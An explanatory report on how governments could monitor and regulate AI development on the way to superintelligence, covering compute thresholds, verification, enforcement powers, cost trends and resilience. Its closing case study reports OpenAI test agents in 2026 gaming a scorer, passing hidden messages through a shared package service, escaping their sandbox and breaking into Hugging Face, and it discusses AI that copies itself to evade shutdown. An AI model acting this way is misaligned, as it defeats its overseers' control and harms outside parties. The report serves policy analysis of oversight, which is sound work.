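# Surveillance and regulatory power for detecting and responding to dangerous AI on the way to superintelligence

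## What could be watched, and what powers could a regulator have?

In debates about superintelligence, surveillance of AI means gathering information about who is building and running advanced AI systems, what equipment they use, and what those systems can do. Regulatory power is a government's legal authority to act on what it learns by demanding more information, refusing permission, halting a project or punishing the people behind it. Some researchers and politicians want governments to have much more of both before anyone builds a superintelligence, roughly an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. Critics say such powers would also apply to ordinary AI work, or that governments would abuse them.

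Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is an intellect far better than human minds at almost every kind of mental work that matters, whatever it runs on. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reserves the word for ability beyond that of an AI that already performs essentially every cognitive task at or above the level of top experts. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, sets a lower bar, using the term for AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026 sets the bar lower still. According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*),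 a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

These differences affect which systems a law would cover. Aguirre thought that "human-competitive" general-purpose AI already existed in early 2025, and a definition that requires only matching humans might well include it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, similarly objects that the bill would cover existing systems. Besides superintelligence, the bill bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, which its sponsors had already said today's models can do.

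The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone uses AI to mount a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon that they could not have made unaided. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats loss of control as a plausible route to human extinction. The third danger is secret development, in which a company or state that has promised to stop, or to test its systems, carries on out of sight and so defeats the precautions against the other two. A regulator therefore has reason to look at users for signs of misuse, inside companies for signs of loss of control, and where nobody has declared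 any activity for secret projects.

### How a frontier model is made, and where an outsider could look

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, which sit in data centres and supply the computing power, or compute. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as examples of the handful of companies that manufacture cutting-edge chips, and points out that they see a good deal of their customers' designs. Hardware is probably easier for outsiders to observe than any other part of AI development, because there are few chip factories and large data centres are buildings that need a large electricity supply.

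The next stage a regulator could watch is training. The model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, scores the output, adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. He calculated that this would take around a billion years if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute thresholds as a proxy for danger because nobody can directly measure, before training, how dangerous a model will be. Operations, by contrast, can be counted. Monitoring electricity use reveals much less, because the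 same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and his co-authors on the treaty expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell which the chips are doing.

Training produces a model's weights, which are in effect a file. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and if the developer publishes them (an open-weight model), anyone can run it on their own machines without telling anybody. Running a model is called inference, and a company with enough chips can run many copies at once. Many of these copies now work as agents, meaning that software connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment so that it can pursue a task through many steps with little human involvement. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is difficult to check even one property of every running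 copy of a model, because the checker must first know that there are no other copies.

Companies use models in-house before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. Outsiders know least about this stage, called internal deployment. Anyone can at least question a released model, though even invited evaluators generally get only this "black box" access and cannot examine the training data, algorithms or weights, according to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*. Outsiders may have no access at all to an internal model, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that they get information about it only when the company chooses to disclose it. Companies fear that competitors will copy them, and states have a similar fear about rivals, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of wrongdoing. But the lack of information matters because companies use internal models to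 build the next ones. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026, as Reason reports, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research and development.

All of these methods assume that the outsider knows where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into two jobs: confirming that the computing an operator has declared was what the operator says it was, and confirming that nobody has undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. An honest company can help a great deal with the first job but hardly at all with the second.

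### Hardware, developers, users and researchers

Proposals for monitoring AI differ most in whom they would monitor. Monitoring hardware means tracking where chips are and what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors use power meters to estimate how much computing took place in a data centre, then check whether the jobs its operator declared add up to that total. Their proposals concern the use of thousands of chips for months, so they would not affect nearly everyone who uses computers. The draft treaty sets a much lower threshold. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect a university laboratory or a small firm, but hardly any households.

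Developers and their models are also few. A regulator needs to know what a model can do and how its developer uses it, and one obvious way to find out is to require regular private reports on the models in internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of such a report into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists stronger measures, including outside evaluations and auditors who work permanently inside the company, as compliance monitors do in finance. The burden falls on a small number of firms and their staff, and the concern is more about trade secrets than personal privacy.

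One mechanism in Scher's catalogue would monitor the content of what AI models are running on declared chips, looking for forbidden research. In practice, that could mean screening people's conversations. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and by December ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If a screening program wrongly flagged one ChatGPT user in a million each week, it would produce about 1,200 false alarms a week from a single company's service.

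There are far fewer researchers than users, but monitoring them would intrude more on each person. Scher's count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate. His 28 mechanisms include software on researchers' work devices that would record their activity for outside inspectors, as well as interviews, sting operations and polygraphs, though he notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as a reliable way to screen people. AI systems are also taking over a growing share of AI research, and a copy of a model is much harder to find than a person with a career and colleagues. But Scher says that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring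 of people.

A government would affect the fewest people by watching only hardware and developers. The argument for going further is that models improve through better algorithms as well as more chips, so they could keep improving under a limit on chips alone. According to an analysis that Scher cites, around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The treaty's drafters want to restrict research for this reason, but they concede that doing so is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

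### From asking to punishing

A regulator's possible responses can be ranked by how much of the decision they take away from the developer.

1. A government can require information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests notice before a frontier training run, an account of the company's physical and computer security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests.
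2. It can inspect, instead of taking the developer's word. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper: a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, which has no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no state has yet used this power.
3. It can require approval, so that a developer who hears nothing must wait. Under the draft treaty, a training run below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would start below models that already exist.)
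4. It can order a stop, to one training run, to a model already in use or to a whole class of work. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had rules and review processes in place. Such an order works best early, since no official can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.
5. It can punish, with fines, damages or prison. Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Between states, punishment mostly means sanctions.

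In practice, these regulatory powers depend on one another. A duty to report is effectively voluntary unless companies face penalties for ignoring it, and a licensing office that cannot inspect AI systems has to rely on applicants' descriptions of them.

Surveillance has limited effect without the authority to act on what it finds. If officials learn that a company is training a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous, but they have no authority over the company, they can only call it or tell the press. This may help, since customers and other governments can respond, but the company still decides what to do. The treaty addresses the same problem between states. Its methods for detecting covert violations can't prevent open ones, so it adds export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, unspecified "other means" of disrupting the work.

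The reverse case is a strict ban with no way of detecting breaches. Malicious actors have little reason to obey it, as Baker and colleagues argue, and well-meaning ones face more competitive pressure to cut corners when they cannot tell whether their rivals are complying. A fine of $1 billion with a 1% chance of discovery costs a rule-breaker $10 million on average, which is small beside the hundreds of millions that a leading model can cost to develop. Scher informally guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The figure is also an average, and the few who carried on would presumably include those whom the law deters least, such as a secret state-backed project.

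Inspection powers have some effect even when inspectors find nothing, because refusing an inspection is itself some evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. For the gravest harms, though, timing matters more than deterrence. A fine cannot bring an escaped AI system back under control, so regulators need warning while a stop order can still help.

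Even perfect enforcement does not help if the rule is the wrong one. A regulator might prove that a developer stayed under a limit on training operations, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that actually reduce the danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

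## Why might surveillance and authority need to grow as AI improves?

A government could pick a level of surveillance that suits today's AI models and leave it there. People who expect it to need steadily more rely on an argument with four premises, though few of them state all four in one place:

1. The harm that a single failure or misuse can cause rises with the capability of the model.
2. The cost of reaching any given capability falls, so more people and organisations can reach it.
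3. The time available to respond shrinks.
4. Defences do not improve fast enough to make up the difference.

Therefore detection must cover more people and equipment, and officials must have authority to act sooner.

The case for watching more people is that dangerous AI is getting cheaper to build, while officials may need to act earlier because they will have less time to respond. Someone who thinks that harm is rising and time is short, but who expects only a handful of companies ever to build dangerous models, should therefore want strong early powers over those companies and no wider surveillance. The conclusion also assumes, without support from the premises, that surveillance would catch most of the dangerous projects and would prevent more damage than it caused, for instance through abuse by the governments that run it.

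### Harm and capability

A better model may make fewer everyday mistakes, so the claim about harm has to concern the worst case. A model can break into a network only if it can find flaws in software, whoever is using it, and a model with that ability may not need a malicious user. In *Locked Down*, Leicht cites the OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instruction.

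In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the models that take the most computing to train, but they allow for exceptions. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took, and similar biological tools might help someone develop a weapon. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He similarly warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*).

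The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. So the premise is probably true of general-purpose models as a group, but the size of a training run only roughly indicates what any one system could do.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Pilz and colleagues describe the fall in cost with a short formula. Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training. The price of hardware fixes how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms fixes what performance p those operations yield:

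p = f_a(f_h(i))

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the images in a standard collection with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of such falling costs. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets better performance for the same money, including the richest developers, who therefore tend to reach each new ability first.

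An example shows how this could affect a rule based on training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train now, and that requirement falls threefold every year. After four years it is 10^26 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Two or three months later it drops below 10^24, the level above which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training. If each dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computing every year, the long-run rate that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives, the computing cost falls about 410-fold over the four years, from $100 million to roughly $240,000.

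The threefold rate is illustrative, and published estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several estimates close to it. One, derived from the falling price of running open-weight models, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which considers only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

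The choice of rate matters a great deal because the rate compounds. The table applies four of these rates to the same 10^26 FLOP capability. Its last column shows how long the training would take on 16 H100 chips, assuming each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen is the most H100s that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP needed after four years | Time on 16 H100s |
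|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 6.3 × 10^24 | 31 years |
| 3-fold | Close to the estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^22 | 18 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7.7 × 10^18 | 20 minutes |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because a rate fitted to a few models over a short period may not hold for four years, and a small cluster would run into other limits, such as memory. But nobody can rule out either the threefold or the tenfold rate. At the threefold rate a rule would work for years, while at the tenfold rate an unmonitored laboratory could get round it in under three weeks.

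Ho acknowledges that the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to reveal long trends. One of his papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could have inflated its estimate of the growth rate as much as ninefold. Ho also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, including data that stronger models produce. If so, followers can catch up cheaply partly because somebody else has already paid to build a leading model.

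Some evidence also suggests that small developers gain less than the headline rates imply. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. That figure partly reflects techniques that some developers keep secret, and the least efficient developer may need 61 times as much compute as the most efficient to reach the same capability. An outsider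 without those techniques would be further behind than the record-setting models indicate.

Most people who want a capable model will never train one, because they can download it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A single release or theft can therefore immediately give many actors a capability that falling training costs would take years to put within their reach. It seems safe to assume that more actors will reach a given capability, though nobody knows how quickly.

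### Less time to respond

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls at a steady rate, the time to respond stays the same from one generation of models to the next. At threefold a year, a developer who can afford a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present ability in about 4.2 years. At tenfold the delay is two years, and at sixtyfold a little over one. The delay shrinks only if the requirement starts falling faster or if small developers close some of the gap in spending. According to Pilz and colleagues, that gap had been widening, because the largest developers were increasing their spending much faster than everybody else.

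The better argument that regulators will have less time to act concerns the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a period of rapid progress in which AI does more and more of the research. It scores capability from 0, for an AI that can automate coding, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, quadrupling the compute devoted to research only doubles the speed of progress, but with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Capability takes about 15 months to rise from 0 to 0.5 and about three more to reach 1. A regulator who needed six months to approve an order would have ample time during the first period but too little during the second.

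The acceleration is an assumption of that model, though, and the evidence for it is thin. Ho reports that estimates of how much extra research effort improves software fall on both sides of the threshold at which progress would keep speeding itself up. If better algorithms help mostly in larger training runs, progress would also have to wait for more chips.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that begins when the danger is obvious will probably be late. The US government could evidently act within days in June 2026, however. According to Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models before release, then within two weeks blocked access to one company's model and the release of another's, and lifted both restrictions by the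 end of the month. But it had no settled aim, and developing one takes longer than imposing restrictions.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument, which covers all technology, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

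Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. A ban on nuclear physics would have made the banned students wonder what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Governments could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but not all of them. Some of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have wanted to, and after a few explosions governments would have turned to informants, police raids and constant monitoring.

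Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve the most serious problems between them. Finally, people's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

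He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up.
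- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident. (The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the planet into an exotic form of matter.)

Universal surveillance is mainly an answer to the Type-1 case. Deterrence fails there because some people do not care whether they are caught. Persuasion does little better. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe with many possible weapons. The state would therefore have to notice preparations and intervene. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously.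 AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

Bostrom describes the system without recommending it, though people sometimes cite this passage as if he did. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he does not judge where the balance lies. The dangers he lists include despotic governments that nobody can overthrow and citizens who become guarded and conventional because everything is recorded. His practical suggestions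 are much more modest, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of materials.

However, Bostrom doubts that partial measures could protect against every kind of black ball. He also argues that waiting for a clear threat may be a mistake, because a monitoring system would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it, but he thinks the risk might be worth accepting.

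AI could create more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. A model that let almost anyone make a biological weapon would create a Type-1 vulnerability. A race to build superintelligence is closer to Type-2a, as Bostrom says in a note, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Surveillance of the general public would not address such a race. Bostrom also suggests that stronger control at home may worsen conflict between states, as it did when modern governments became able to conscript and tax on a large scale. The hypothesis therefore supports mass surveillance only to the extent that the danger comes from large numbers of people with access to capable models.

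### Watching a few companies to avoid watching everyone

Since only a few companies build leading models, several writers infer that light monitoring of them now could spare everybody else harsher surveillance later.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, gives the most detailed version of this argument. To prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, a government only has to watch the clusters large enough to train one. Once the model exists, officials must watch every cluster that could run it, including very small ones. He knows of no way for a developer to prove that it has deleted every copy, since ordinary training scatters copies across many chips. Barnett also ranks the ways governments could lose control by how hard each is to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are "almost impossible" to reverse, the spread of untracked chips is difficult,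 and states' refusal to accept inspections is reversible. Because nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are, he wants governments to act early by locating existing chips, encouraging small customers to rent computing through the cloud instead of buying hardware, and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities and protect whistleblowers.

Winter and Bullock reach a similar programme from nearly the opposite position. They oppose a treaty against frontier development and want governments to avoid overregulation for now. They fear that an unprepared government will panic later and regulate harshly or incompetently. Leicht similarly argues that laws a legislature passes in a hurry after a shock, like the US PATRIOT Act, tend to hand power to the executive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-Five Theses on AI* (2024) adds that rules aimed at uses of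 AI often cover far more of the economy than rules aimed at a few laboratories. It calls compute thresholds the lightest and best-targeted option, but only as a temporary measure.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. The essay compares this to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories, pharmacies and doctors but have not turned the country into a police state. It estimates that the chip industry is now more heavily regulated than about half of American industries, and that under Plan A it would be more heavily regulated than about 95% of them. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which the essay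 accepts as a real loss of freedom.

That seems a fair answer to people who call any tracking of chips Orwellian, but only while dangerous AI needs equipment that ordinary people don't have. Plan A estimates that with today's algorithms, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, matching that model in four years would take about 0.1% of them.

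The argument fails if a dangerous model's weights are already in circulation, if officials have no power to stop a training run, or if a rival country builds the model instead. Even if none of this happens, the argument weakens over time. Barnett says that as algorithms improve, governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well, perhaps by tracking and interviewing researchers. Light monitoring can give people time, but whether it prevents harsher surveillance depends on how they use it.

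Light monitoring also risks leading to heavier monitoring. Leicht expects this of an American order that gives the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models are a security matter and lets the government see them before release. He argues that once officials have had a model for four weeks, they will notice that they could delay it, and the company will find it hard to object. Winter and Bullock themselves say that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, which is a reason to be careful even about those that look harmless. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, David Schneider-Joseph objects to the most severe measures because whoever controlled the world's computing supply would have enormous power, which he thinks could itself cause a catastrophe.

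### Building defences instead

A rival view is that dangerous capabilities will spread, so most of the effort should go into making society harder to hurt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments could not keep enforcing limits on who has capable AI, and that trying would concentrate the technology in a few hands and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen. For example, a filter that catches fraudulent emails works whether a person or a model wrote them, and nobody needs to know who owns which chips for it to work.

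*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an engineered virus, these might be checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better ventilation in public buildings, and treatment for people who fall ill. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means quickly developing technologies that favour defenders. Bostrom recommends a similar approach, which he calls differential technological development, but he expects it to fail where attack keeps a permanent advantage.

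Resilience has a large advantage over surveillance because it does not require finding the attacker. Better ventilation, for example, helps against both a natural epidemic and a virus from a laboratory that no inspector knew about. Resilience also works without an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Bernardi and colleagues point out that controls on development hinder useful applications as well as harmful ones, and become less feasible as the number of developers grows. If the falling-cost argument is right, we should expect that number to grow.

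Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in a 2025 essay that governments should prepare defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when almost anyone can get a model with that ability. The delay calculated earlier is one estimate of the buffer's length. For somebody with a hundredth of the leader's compute, it is about four years if costs fall threefold a year, two if they fall tenfold, and a little over one at MIRI's rate. Open-weight models can make it much shorter. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2026 that open models would take six to twelve months to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried the US government.

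For software, even a short buffer could be useful. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the best models could use them to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. When everyone's models are about equally good, the companies with the most chips can still run more copies. But the repairs only help once the operators of hospitals, banks and power stations install them. Controls on access can also hinder this work, because a government that withholds a model from attackers also withholds it from most defenders. According to Leicht, the US government stopped Anthropic from widening Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected organisations early access to a powerful model.

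Biological threats are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one, and that the spread of some biological capabilities could be an unacceptable risk. A defender also has to make, test and distribute physical things. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but they still won approval in Western countries about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, when the pandemic had already killed well over a million people. Refitting the ventilation of a country's buildings would take far longer than any of the buffers above, so this work would have to start before a model with the relevant ability exists. The premise that defences lag behind is therefore too sweeping, since it may hold for engineered disease but not for much of cybersecurity.

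The two approaches overlap more than their supporters tend to suggest. An adaptation buffer only helps people who know it has begun, and the companies that build leading models are usually the first to find out. Pilz and colleagues therefore want those companies to test for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments. Someone who puts resilience first still has good reason to support such reporting duties for frontier developers. A company that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA is also carrying out surveillance, though of a few customers buying a particular product rather than of everyone who owns a computer.

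Loss of control is the hardest case for resilience, because the AI might adapt to each defence. Barnett considers a dangerous system that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and work around attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down global internet infrastructure. He doubts that even these would be certain to work, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

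## How quickly was a dangerous AI system noticed in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed within about two and a half days. OpenAI took about nine days to recognise that its own agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen warning signs in May. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine some of its records. The incident is therefore probably the best public evidence of how long a company can take to notice that its AI is doing something dangerous.

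The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking so that it could measure their full capabilities. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

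In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in this way, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They believed it checked how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

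### From the first message to the public reports

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to Artifactory, the first known case of their doing so |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet without permission; at around this time an OpenAI team sees both the messages and unauthorised internet access |
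| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | At 04:38 a Hugging Face server discloses internal data to the agents; at 16:07 they run their own commands on one |
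| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 19 July | At 12:03 a security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems; at 17:37 staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
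| 29 July–16 August | Outside investigators visit OpenAI three times |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The starting date moved earlier as OpenAI learned more. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used OpenAI's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference to build a timeline that begins with a training run on 7 May. Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI's technical report dated the first file to 20 April.

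Accounts of the incident also measure different intervals. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week afterwards, counting from the end of the attack on 13 July to 20 July. The delay was nine days from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data, and 55 days from 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet without permission. One OpenAI team saw that unauthorised access almost at once, but OpenAI did not discover what the agents had gone on to do until 20 July.

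The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *Anatomy* also describes recovered actions spanning about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but that period starts two days before the agents got in. OpenAI estimates that the agents took "under 13 hours" to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control across several groups of machines.

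Hugging Face was quicker partly because it was looking for intruders in the right place. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted its security alerts, and the combination of several signals exposed the attack. The company has not said at what hour this happened, but it did say that the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

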